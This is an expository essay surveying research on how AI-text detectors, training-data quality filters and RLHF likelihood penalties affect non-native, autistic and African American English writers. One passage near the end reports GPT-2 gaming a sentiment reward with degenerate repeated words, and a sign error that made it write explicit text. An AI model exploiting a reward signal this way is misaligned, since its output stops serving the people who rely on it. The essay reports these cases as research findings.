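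Better evidence comes from experiments that change a text's errors or vocabulary while leaving most of it alone. When Liang and colleagues asked for richer word choices, perplexity rose, as the account predicts. Smirnov instead corrected the grammar of learners' English essays, changing as little else as possible. The probability a detector assigned to machine authorship rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as it did for native speakers' writing after correction. Correcting newspaper articles that were already clean made almost no difference, so the rise probably came from the improved grammar.

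Professional editing has a similar effect on some detectors and the opposite effect on others. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, obtained from an editing company, and on the versions corrected by native-speaking editors. Among documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no ChatGPT text, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 per cent of the originals and 32 per cent of the edited versions. But MAGE, which was trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, flagged 17 per cent of the originals and 8 per cent of the edited versions. The size of these changes differs by a few percentage points between the paper's tables, but the direction is the same.

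### The same threshold in different registers

The Czech study also scored news websites, Wikipedia articles and abstracts of theses from 2020 and 2021. The last column below shows the estimated share of human texts of each kind that fall under 2.72 nats, the threshold from the general corpus. The estimates are based on the reported averages and standard deviations and again assume a normal distribution.

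| Czech texts | By people (nats per token) | By GPT-4o (nats per token) | Human texts that the threshold would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus | 3.30 | 2.14 | 2% |
| News websites | 2.82 | 1.89 | 39% |
| Wikipedia | 2.40 | 1.67 | 86% |
| Thesis abstracts | 2.34 | | 85% |
| Learners' essays | 3.48 | | 9% |
| Native schoolchildren's essays | 3.19 | | 17% |

Human-written Wikipedia articles are 0.90 nats per token more predictable than the general corpus, about three times the difference between learners and native schoolchildren. A detector with this threshold would wrongly flag few of the learners' texts as AI-written, but most of the human-written thesis abstracts. The scores don't show that thesis abstracts are Czech students' most natural prose.

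Al Ali and colleagues think Wikipedia and news articles score so low partly because Llama's training data included such texts. The abstracts may be predictable because students use a small stock of phrases to state aims, methods and results. Some of the students who wrote abstracts from 2023 to 2025 very probably used a chatbot, but the average loss for those years was 2.33 nats, almost exactly the same as before ChatGPT.

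Within each register, GPT-4o's texts were still more predictable than people's. A threshold halfway between the human and GPT-4o averages for Wikipedia articles would flag about 11 per cent of the human articles instead of 86 per cent, and would still catch about 97 per cent of GPT-4o's. A detector that adjusts its threshold to a text's register can therefore do much better than one with a single threshold, because it compares the writer with people doing the same kind of writing.

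In English, too, detectors can be more likely to flag people who write polished standard prose than people who don't. Edited English is the human writing closest to what chatbots produce. Smirnov trained a detector on labelled examples. At its default setting, it flagged 70 per cent of formal essays by native-speaking students and 34 per cent of *New York Times* articles, and it gave the median formal essay a 99.5 per cent probability of being machine-written. Smirnov also reports that between 74 and 98 per cent of texts from commercial chatbots in 2025 had lower perplexities than the median text by a professional writer.

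The wording of a prompt can also affect a text's score. Kirichenko had four model families write Russian texts for 45 tasks, each worded several ways, and scored the texts on four measures of how machine-like they were. For the same model, changing the wording lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth. In the same study, a classifier given only each text's source separated human from machine texts almost perfectly. Researchers who take their human and machine texts from different sources can easily end up with a detector that recognises the sources.

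### Dividing by the human probability

A threshold on perplexity leaves out half of the relevant evidence. To decide whether a machine wrote a text *x*, one should compare how probable the text is as machine writing with how probable it is as human writing:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{machine})}{p(x\mid\text{human})}$$

Smirnov explains that a perplexity detector uses a rough substitute for the top of this fraction and drops the bottom. Suppose a thesis abstract and a personal letter both have a loss of 2.0 nats per token under a model of chatbot writing. Under a model of human writing in the same register, the abstract has a loss of 2.1 and the letter 2.8. The logarithm of the ratio is then 0.1 nats per token for the abstract and 0.8 for the letter, or 10 and 80 nats over 100 tokens. The letter is therefore much stronger evidence of a chatbot, but a perplexity detector would treat the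 two alike.

Nobody knows the true probability of a text as human writing, but some detectors approximate the correction. Binoculars, for example, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable another model's predictions are under that same model. Park and colleagues found that, among the documents from before ChatGPT, a plain likelihood detector flagged 99.8 per cent of the unedited originals, while Binoculars flagged almost none. These rates depend heavily on the thresholds, and a detector that flags nearly everything may have a badly chosen one.

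Smirnov measured how often a randomly chosen formal text by a person gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen informal one, which doesn't require a threshold. A result of 50 per cent means neither register is favoured. The figure was 67.5 per cent for average loss and 45.4 per cent for Binoculars. Correcting for how predictable human writing is can therefore remove the penalty on formal prose, at least in this test.

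Smirnov is more pessimistic about detectors used on text from unfamiliar chatbots. To catch 90 per cent of such text, the trained detector had to flag 69 per cent of formal human writing from other collections. Among 56 publicly available detectors, those that coped best with new chatbots tended to treat formal writers worst. Smirnov concludes that a detector can't both treat formal writers fairly and detect new models well. He bases this conclusion on the many remedies that failed in the experiments, so it doesn't rule out one that works.

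### Detectors that do not calculate perplexity

Many current detectors never calculate perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues built two such detectors for Czech, one from word frequencies and one by training a Czech language model on labelled examples, and also tested a commercial detector called Plagramme. Within each collection of texts, they measured how strongly lower losses correlated with more machine-like scores. The average correlations were no stronger than 0.2, and none of the detectors was consistently biased against learners of Czech. Plagramme wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the learners' essays and 1 per cent of the schoolchildren's.

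But on the English essays from 2023, Plagramme still flagged 23 per cent of those by learners and none of those by American schoolchildren. That is far below the earlier average of 61 per cent for learners, but about 21 of the 91 learners would still be falsely accused. Perplexity doesn't seem to be the reason, since it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores on these essays.

A detector's verdict can depend on formatting that readers can't see. The trained Czech detector at first flagged only 28 per cent of the schoolchildren's essays, compared with 48 per cent of the learners'. The researchers then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look the same as ordinary spaces. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58 per cent of the schoolchildren's essays, and the apparent bias against learners disappeared.

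A weak correlation with Llama's perplexity also doesn't prove that predictability has no influence on a detector. Smirnov measured how typical a text was according to the trained detector's own internal representation, and this measure correlated strongly with the detector's score (|r| = 0.94). GPT-2's loss on the same texts had no significant relation to the score once Smirnov had matched the texts for length. The Czech results show that a detector can work without following one particular model's perplexity, but they don't show that its scores are unrelated to how typical the language is.

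### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that readers and detectors mistake their writing for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this with 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They used only one post per writer and excluded general posts by anyone who had also written in the autism forums. They ran every post through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

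| Posts | Autism forums flagged | General forums flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Posts cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratios are adjusted for other features such as perplexity and average sentence length. An odds ratio of 1.25 means that the odds of being flagged as machine-written were a quarter higher for posts from the autism forums. Since shorter posts were more likely to be flagged and the autism posts tended to be short, the researchers repeated the test on the 33,216 posts with more than 300 words, cutting each to 300. The relative difference grew, but it still amounted to only about five extra flagged posts in a thousand.

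Low perplexity can't explain this difference, because the two groups of posts had nearly the same average perplexity. If anything, the average was slightly higher for the autism posts. Chambers and Kelley note that researchers have described autistic people's language both as repetitive and as full of unusual phrases, which would affect perplexity in opposite ways. The posts may also have differed in topic, which can affect a detector's output.

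The researchers suspect that the true difference is larger, since the general forums surely include some autistic writers and the autism forums some writers who aren't autistic. Mixing the groups would hide part of a real difference, but it wouldn't correct for a difference in topic. The study also tested only one detector, which was built to detect text from a 2019 model. The results are reasonable evidence of a small bias in that detector, but they don't show how autistic students fare with the detectors that schools use now.

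Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for their schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The way perplexity detectors treat AAE can't easily explain the difference, because they flag text with low perplexity and AAE usually gets high perplexity. We can't tell from the survey figures whether the accusations began with a detector or with a teacher's suspicion. If teachers were already more suspicious of Black students, a fairer detector would solve only part of the problem.

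### What a rewrite takes out

In *Voice Under Revision*, three chatbots rewrote people's personal stories and made them more predictable. The 300 originals, which included oral histories and Reddit posts, had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2. The table also gives the average size, in standard deviations, of the changes in 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and commas.

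| Chatbot | Perplexity after rewriting | Average change in style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 1.45 |

GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity the most but changed the style the least, while Gemini did the reverse. So the fall in perplexity is a poor guide to how much of the writer's style was lost.

All three changed the stories in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent. The rewritten stories had fewer causal words such as "because" and fewer verbs for what the narrator did or saw. They had more abstract nouns and more phrases such as "looking back". One person had described a break-up in long, loose sentences, ending with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 divided the story into tidy sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying". In an oral history, an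 insurance executive spoke of working out what costs are "gonna be" next year, and Gemini turned this into a statement about accurate forecasting.

The rewrites also used a wider range of words, with one standard measure of vocabulary diversity rising by 53 per cent even though perplexity fell. A richer vocabulary made the TOEFL essays harder to predict when ChatGPT edited them, but it doesn't always have that effect, because a writer can use many different words that are each predictable in polished prose. The TOEFL essays were originally unusually predictable, while many of the personal stories were informal. Perhaps chatbots move both towards their own usual style, which would raise the perplexity of the essays and lower that of the stories.

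Asking the chatbots to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by about a third. The instruction limited what they added more than what they removed. Emotional words and long words increased less than before, but the chatbots still removed first-person pronouns and words such as "because" at nearly the same rate. Even with this instruction, Claude added "something inside me shifted" to a plain account of messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy.

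## Quality filters and whose writing they remove

A chatbot's style depends partly on its training text, and developers choose much of that text with scores like those that AI-text detectors use. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive includes menus, cookie warnings, lists of search terms and a lot of spam. To avoid spending computing time on these, developers use quality filters, which are rules or models that select pages for the corpus. A filter that removes most of the junk also removes some pages that people wrote for others to read, and it may remove some writers' pages more often than others'.

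### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built a filter that uses likelihood directly. They first deleted duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70 per cent of the text, and sorted the pages by language. For each of 48 languages, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia. Each model predicts a token from only the four before it, which makes it fast enough to score billions of pages. The team computed each page's perplexity under the Wikipedia model for its language, then split the pages in each language into three equal groups, called the head, middle and tail in order of increasing perplexity.

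Journalism and other well-written prose ended up in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also blog comments that read like speech and forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues considered these valid texts whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, and they chose not to use perplexity to delete pages. Yet *Dolma* (2024), which describes another large corpus, notes that people often interpret the three groups as high, medium and low quality.

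The researchers set separate cut-offs for each language because perplexities were more spread out in some languages than in others. They thought this reflected the size of each Wikipedia more than the quality of the web pages. They did not set separate cut-offs for varieties within a language, so an English page in dialect had to meet the same cut-off as an English newspaper article to be placed in the head.

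### A classifier that compares two kinds of text

For GPT-3, the model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference texts from unfiltered web pages. The reference texts included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The classifier gives each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that more closely resemble the reference texts.

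OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which large values are rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. With OpenAI's settings, the probability of keeping a page works out as

$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-9}$$

The chance that OpenAI's filter keeps a page is 100 per cent for a score of 1, 42 per cent for 0.9, 2.6 per cent for 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for 0. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also a few that were unlike the reference texts.

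The exponent determines how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open corpus whose builders used a similar classifier. An exponent of 9 would have kept 6 per cent of their pages. They chose 3, which kept 24 per cent, because that left the amount of text they needed.

A classifier and a perplexity filter can rank pages very differently even if both use Wikipedia as the reference. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text, gives a page *x* the score

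$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

As with AI-text detectors, comparing two probabilities can give a different result from perplexity alone. Suppose a recipe and a poem have 200 tokens each. The recipe averages 3.00 nats per token under a model of the reference texts and 2.98 under a model of the web. The poem averages 4.00 and 4.02 under the same two models. A perplexity filter ranks the recipe higher, because its perplexity is 20 and the poem's is 55. The classifier, which compares the two models, gives the recipe 0.02 and the poem 0.98, because a difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

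A classifier can therefore give a high score to a page in an unusual variety of language if that variety is even rarer on the web at large than in the reference texts. Real classifiers only approximate this ratio, often from counts of words and short phrases.

### Rules about words and symbols

DeepMind's researchers wrote rules by hand to filter the web pages used to train Gopher, the model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). At least 80 per cent of the words on a page had to contain a letter, and the page could not repeat words or phrases too often. It also had to contain at least two of eight common words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

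The common-word rule puts African American English (AAE) at little disadvantage. Its list does not include "is" or "are", so leaving them out does not count against a page, and the habitual "be" counts in a page's favour. Very short pages and songs with long choruses are more likely to break the rules.

Rules of this kind also remove different pages than a perplexity filter would. When Dolma's builders applied rules from Gopher and another corpus, the proportions of pages in CCNet's three groups did not change, a result *Dolma* calls surprising.

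Some developers also filter text with a list of forbidden words. When Google created the C4 corpus in 2019, it removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities.

### Grades copied from a larger model

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that uses no fixed set of reference texts. The developers used Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the grades and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens. The pages they kept, called FineWeb-Edu, contain 1.3 trillion tokens. Other developers have since trained models on FineWeb-Edu, including the French-English model in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025).

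The grades depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or less to the usual cut-off of 3.

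A rewrite may also make a page clearer, so the higher score isn't always a mistake. To check the grades, three people graded each of 100 documents using the instructions that FineWeb's developers had given Llama. Their grades were on average 0.77 points lower than the large model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference on ordinary pages may be smaller.

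### Filters in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use most of these methods, often together. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends Gopher's common-word rule to other languages by finding the most frequent words in each. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German model for phones, uses a list of profanities and rules adapted from Gopher. For an Arabic model, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) combines rules with one classifier for quality and another for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz name Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used classifiers to filter data.

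Perplexity is less popular as a filter than it was, and Nait Saada and colleagues count it among the older methods. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish too little about their filters for outsiders to know which they use.

The reference texts have changed too. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports experiments with many, including Wikipedia, collections of instructions with answers, and popular Reddit answers. *MiniCPM4* (2025) adds textbook-style text written by language models, so a web page may now have to resemble a language model's writing to be included in training data.

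The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists grammatical errors and factual inaccuracies as examples of low-quality data. Anyone who filters out grammatical errors has to decide which dialect's grammar to apply, since "she be working" is correct in AAE but an error in Standard American English (SAE).

### Student newspapers under GPT-3's filter

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica. They trained it on 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText, and on the same amount of Common Crawl. The replica classified new examples from these two groups with 92 per cent accuracy. The reference texts come from a narrow range of sources. In the open copy of WebText, 1 per cent of the websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

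To find out how the filter treats other writers, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. A light-hearted interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on Nike's advertisement with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

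The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared the averages with features of the school and its area. The table shows how the average score changes with each feature when the others stay the same.

| Feature | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
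| Twice the median home value | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Twice as many students per teacher | −0.7 (not significant) |

Each of these effects is modest, but they can add up. Suppose one school has 2,400 students and is in an entirely urban county, in an area where the median home costs $800,000 and 70 per cent of adults have degrees. Another has 300 students and is in an entirely rural county, where the median home costs $100,000 and 15 per cent of adults have degrees. The regression predicts that the urban school's articles will score about 15 points higher on average. But the features together account for only 14 per cent of the variation between schools (*R*² = 0.14), so they predict any particular school's score poorly.

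The regression also does not control for the articles' topics. If urban students write more about national politics and rural students more about school events, the difference in scores may come from their topics rather than their English.

The study also doesn't show that the filter penalises AAE. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school to their analysis, the share of Black students had no significant effect. But school newspapers are poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because students probably write most of their articles in standard English. When the researchers instead added the Republican share of the vote, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. These features are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate.

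The filter's scores were also largely unrelated to other ideas of quality. They did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones (*p* = 0.085). An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

On 12,100 TOEFL essays, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those about whether a guided group is the best way to travel averaged 0.05. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and nonfiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

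OpenAI's filter scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, so "quality" is a misleading name for the score. OpenAI never said that the filter could recognise true news or good poetry, and a filter can remove spam well without doing either.

### Websites and the people who made them

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with a page on which the creators describe themselves, and extracted the creators' interests, locations and, for individuals, occupations and other roles. They then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters. Five of these score a page's resemblance to reference texts, four detect whether it is in English, and one applies Gopher's rules.

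For the filters that give scores, Lucy and colleagues simulated two policies, usually removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages or keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. Under the first policy, the replica of GPT-3's filter removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages, and a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 25 per cent of quilters' pages. Under the second, the GPT-3 replica kept 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages. The researchers conclude that such classifiers act partly as filters for topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to get lower scores, but the relationship was weak.

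Perplexity under a Wikipedia model behaved differently. When the researchers ranked 50 topics by average score, its ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with that of a program for detecting English, but only 0.38 with that of a classifier also trained on Wikipedia. Both perplexity and the English detector gave poor scores to fashion sites and online shops, whose pages are often little more than lists of products. At this broad level, low perplexity seems mainly to indicate that a page contains ordinary English sentences, which is a reasonable requirement for a filter. But a correlation between topic averages can't show how perplexity ranks two pages on the same topic in different dialects.

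English detectors can also disadvantage some people who write in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages included text in other languages, but the detectors also misclassified English text containing the names of local people, places and products. Asian pages still got the lowest English scores after adjustment for topic and length.

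In some results, the filters did not favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but the filters generally favoured individuals. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

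### African American English in training corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for AAE in 12 mostly English training corpora. They used a classifier that estimates from a text's words how likely it is to be in AAE, and they sampled the largest corpora. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | How its builders selected web pages | Documents labelled as AAE |
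|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Few filters | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Mostly rules | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and a list of forbidden words | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | Links with upvotes on Reddit | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Mostly rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a classifier | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | A classifier for Wikipedia-like text | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb's rules and grades for educational value | 0.0009% |

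These shares are very rough. The classifier learned from tweets, and three AAE speakers who checked about a thousand of the C4 texts often disagreed with its results. They found AAE features in 45 per cent of the texts to which it gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Nobody knows how much AAE the classifier missed, so the true shares could be higher or lower. Since many AAE speakers write in standard English online, one wouldn't expect AAE's share of documents to match its share of speakers.

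Comparing a corpus before and after filtering is more informative. The share of documents labelled as AAE is about 30 times smaller in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from, so a document with that label was about a thirtieth as likely as an average document to pass the educational filter.

C4's list of forbidden words removed 37 per cent of the documents labelled as African American English (AAE), compared with about 8 per cent of all documents. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common grammatical feature of the AAE documents before this filtering, but was much less prominent afterwards. Presumably writers who left out these verbs also used more of the forbidden words.

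The table also suggests how a filter like GPT-3's could penalise AAE. Documents labelled as AAE are about a quarter as common in OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText, as in RefinedWeb. If pages differed only in dialect, an ideal classifier trained on these two corpora would give an AAE page a score of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.12), or 0.2. OpenAI's sampling rule would then keep 0.5 per cent of such pages, compared with 2.6 per cent of pages scoring 0.5.

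Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts labelled as AAE and SAE. Thirteen scored the SAE texts higher on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference. Topic may be the reason, because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and many of the texts labelled as AAE mention rappers. In Lucy and colleagues' simulation, a Wikipedia classifier kept 10 per cent of all pages but 21 per cent of those about music. However, other filters that included Wikipedia among their reference texts still favoured SAE.

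The 13 results are also weaker evidence about dialect than they look. The dialect classifier gave every text labelled as AAE a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the AAE speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of such texts as AAE. Some filters may therefore have given low scores to lists of rappers' names, not AAE. The texts labelled as AAE were also about 35 per cent shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most filters give lower scores to shorter pages. Running the same filters on paired texts like Yang's would be a better test.

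Some of the text that filters remove is no loss to AAE speakers. The three annotators also judged whether each AAE text was stereotyped and whether it was inappropriate for a chatbot ever to write. Both problems were more common before C4's builders applied the list of forbidden words. Even afterwards, they considered 24.5 per cent of the AAE texts stereotyped and 28.9 per cent inappropriate. They thought 51 per cent were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts, such as a post with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12 per cent of the documents labelled as AAE in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but differ from how people talk or write to a chatbot.

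The annotators agreed only slightly about which text was inappropriate, and no more than expected by chance about which was stereotyped, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the examples are real, and if a filter let in more text of this kind, a model trained on it could learn a caricature of AAE.

### Whether filtering makes better models

Developers can reply that they use filters because the resulting models are better, which doesn't require them to believe that standard English is better than other varieties. There is plenty of evidence that filtering improves models. Wenzek and colleagues trained simple word representations on each third of their English pages, and accuracy on a test of word relationships was 77.9 per cent for the head and 62.0 per cent for the tail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI's sampling rule improved the model's loss on several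 kinds of text from outside the training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens than one trained on another open corpus to reach the same score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Too much filtering can also make models worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested a filter like GPT-3's at several strengths, keeping 40 gigabytes of text each time. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the models trained on the most heavily filtered text did worse on downstream tasks.

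A filter that improves a model may not be selecting better writing. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on pages that classifiers had selected using different reference sets. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, very strict selection made the models worse at predicting the reference texts. The researchers explain that a page can score highly because it is unlike the rest of the web, as well as because it is like the reference texts. The best ARC-Easy results came from using ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, which is good preparation for that test but not a general definition of quality.

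Nait Saada and colleagues also suggest a way to tell a difference in quality from other differences. If the rejected pages are noisier versions of the good ones, a model trained on the good pages should predict the rejected pages better than a model trained on the rejected pages does. This happened with artificial mixtures of clean and damaged documents, but not with pages that the classifiers had ranked. They conclude that the classifiers capture something closer to style or subject matter than to quality.

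The benefits of filtering may also depend on how much computing power developers have. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the tokens. They compared the models by their average loss on three collections of cleaner English text, including FineWeb-Edu. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, after enough passes through the data. The rejected pages therefore helped the larger models predict even the kind of text that developers use filters to find.

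Mohri and colleagues estimate that for their full 240-trillion-token collection, training without a filter would become better than filtering at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain useful while computing power is scarce. If they are right, developers reject most of these pages because a model learns more from other pages with the same computing power, not because the rejected pages would permanently harm it.

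### What the benchmarks reward

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested which registers, or kinds of text, produce good models. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens from one register or a mixture, and averaged each model's accuracy over nine common benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |
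| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Descriptions of people and things | 45.2% |
| All registers, in the proportions found on the web | 45.7% |
| Mixture of instructions, information, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |

Training on news produced one of the weaker models, while training on opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, produced one of the stronger ones. Filters like GPT-3's tend to have the opposite preference. In the simulations by Lucy and colleagues, the three classifiers trained on popular or cited web pages favoured news sites more than any other topic, and all three removed blogs at above-average rates. Developers who used such filters can't assume that every filter preference helped their models.

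This evidence gives more support to the educational filters, since they select text closer to instructions and descriptions. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model for each kind of text, so small differences between them may be due to chance. News might also be more useful in a mixture than alone.

The ranking depends on what the benchmarks test. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others on questions about physical tasks, but was among the worst on MMLU. The model trained on both stories and news was good at questions about social situations and poor at difficult science questions. None of the nine benchmarks tests poetry, and Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the model trained on lyrics at a disadvantage.

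Deas and colleagues make a similar point about AAE. Developers use benchmarks to help choose their training text, and these benchmarks come largely from sources such as exams and video captions, where AAE is rare. A model trained on text with every AAE page filtered out would probably score no worse on them. The benchmark results in *Register Always Matters* and the losses in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* don't show how filtering affects a model's predictions of AAE either.

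AAE speakers do benefit from better models, even when developers choose them with such benchmarks. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 did far better in AAE than a small Llama model did in standard English. This is a good argument for filtering, but it doesn't justify removing AAE in particular. Documents labelled as AAE make up about 0.03 per cent of FineWeb, and the educational filter keeps about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. If the filter kept all the documents labelled as AAE, and these were of average length, they would make up only about 0.3 per cent of the filtered corpus. That is probably too little to lower benchmark scores much, though someone would still have to separate the AAE from the advertisements and lists of rappers' names.

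## How a likelihood penalty shapes what a model learns to write

Filters affect which text a base model learns from. Developers often use likelihood again when they turn that model into a chatbot, by penalising it for writing replies to which an earlier version of the model assigns a low probability.

Developers usually start by training the base model on example answers. They then ask people which of several replies is best, and train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts these judgements. Finally, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

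### Training without the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this kind of training to make GPT-2 continue book passages in a chosen style. In one test, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text sounded. When the researchers rewarded nothing else, GPT-2 wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had been trained on product reviews and had not been trained to give lower scores to text that nobody would write.

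The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps continuations close to the kind of text the reward model can assess, and it makes the model less likely to settle on a single high-scoring text. Human judges rated only the style of the continuations, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A programming error showed how effective the penalty was. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but it also changed the penalty so that the model still stayed close to the reference model. GPT-2 then wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings, because the judges had been told to rate such text lowest.

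Ziegler and colleagues call text further from the reference "less natural". Their reference for these tasks was GPT-2, further trained on a collection of books, with a temperature of 0.7. Anyone would call repeating "easily" unnatural, but a well-formed sentence in African American English (AAE) could also be unlikely under a model of those books, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

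### The objective and its solution

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives to reply *y* after prompt *x*, $\pi$ the model in training and *r* the reward. Trainers maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the replies that the new model writes, so the penalty splits into two parts:

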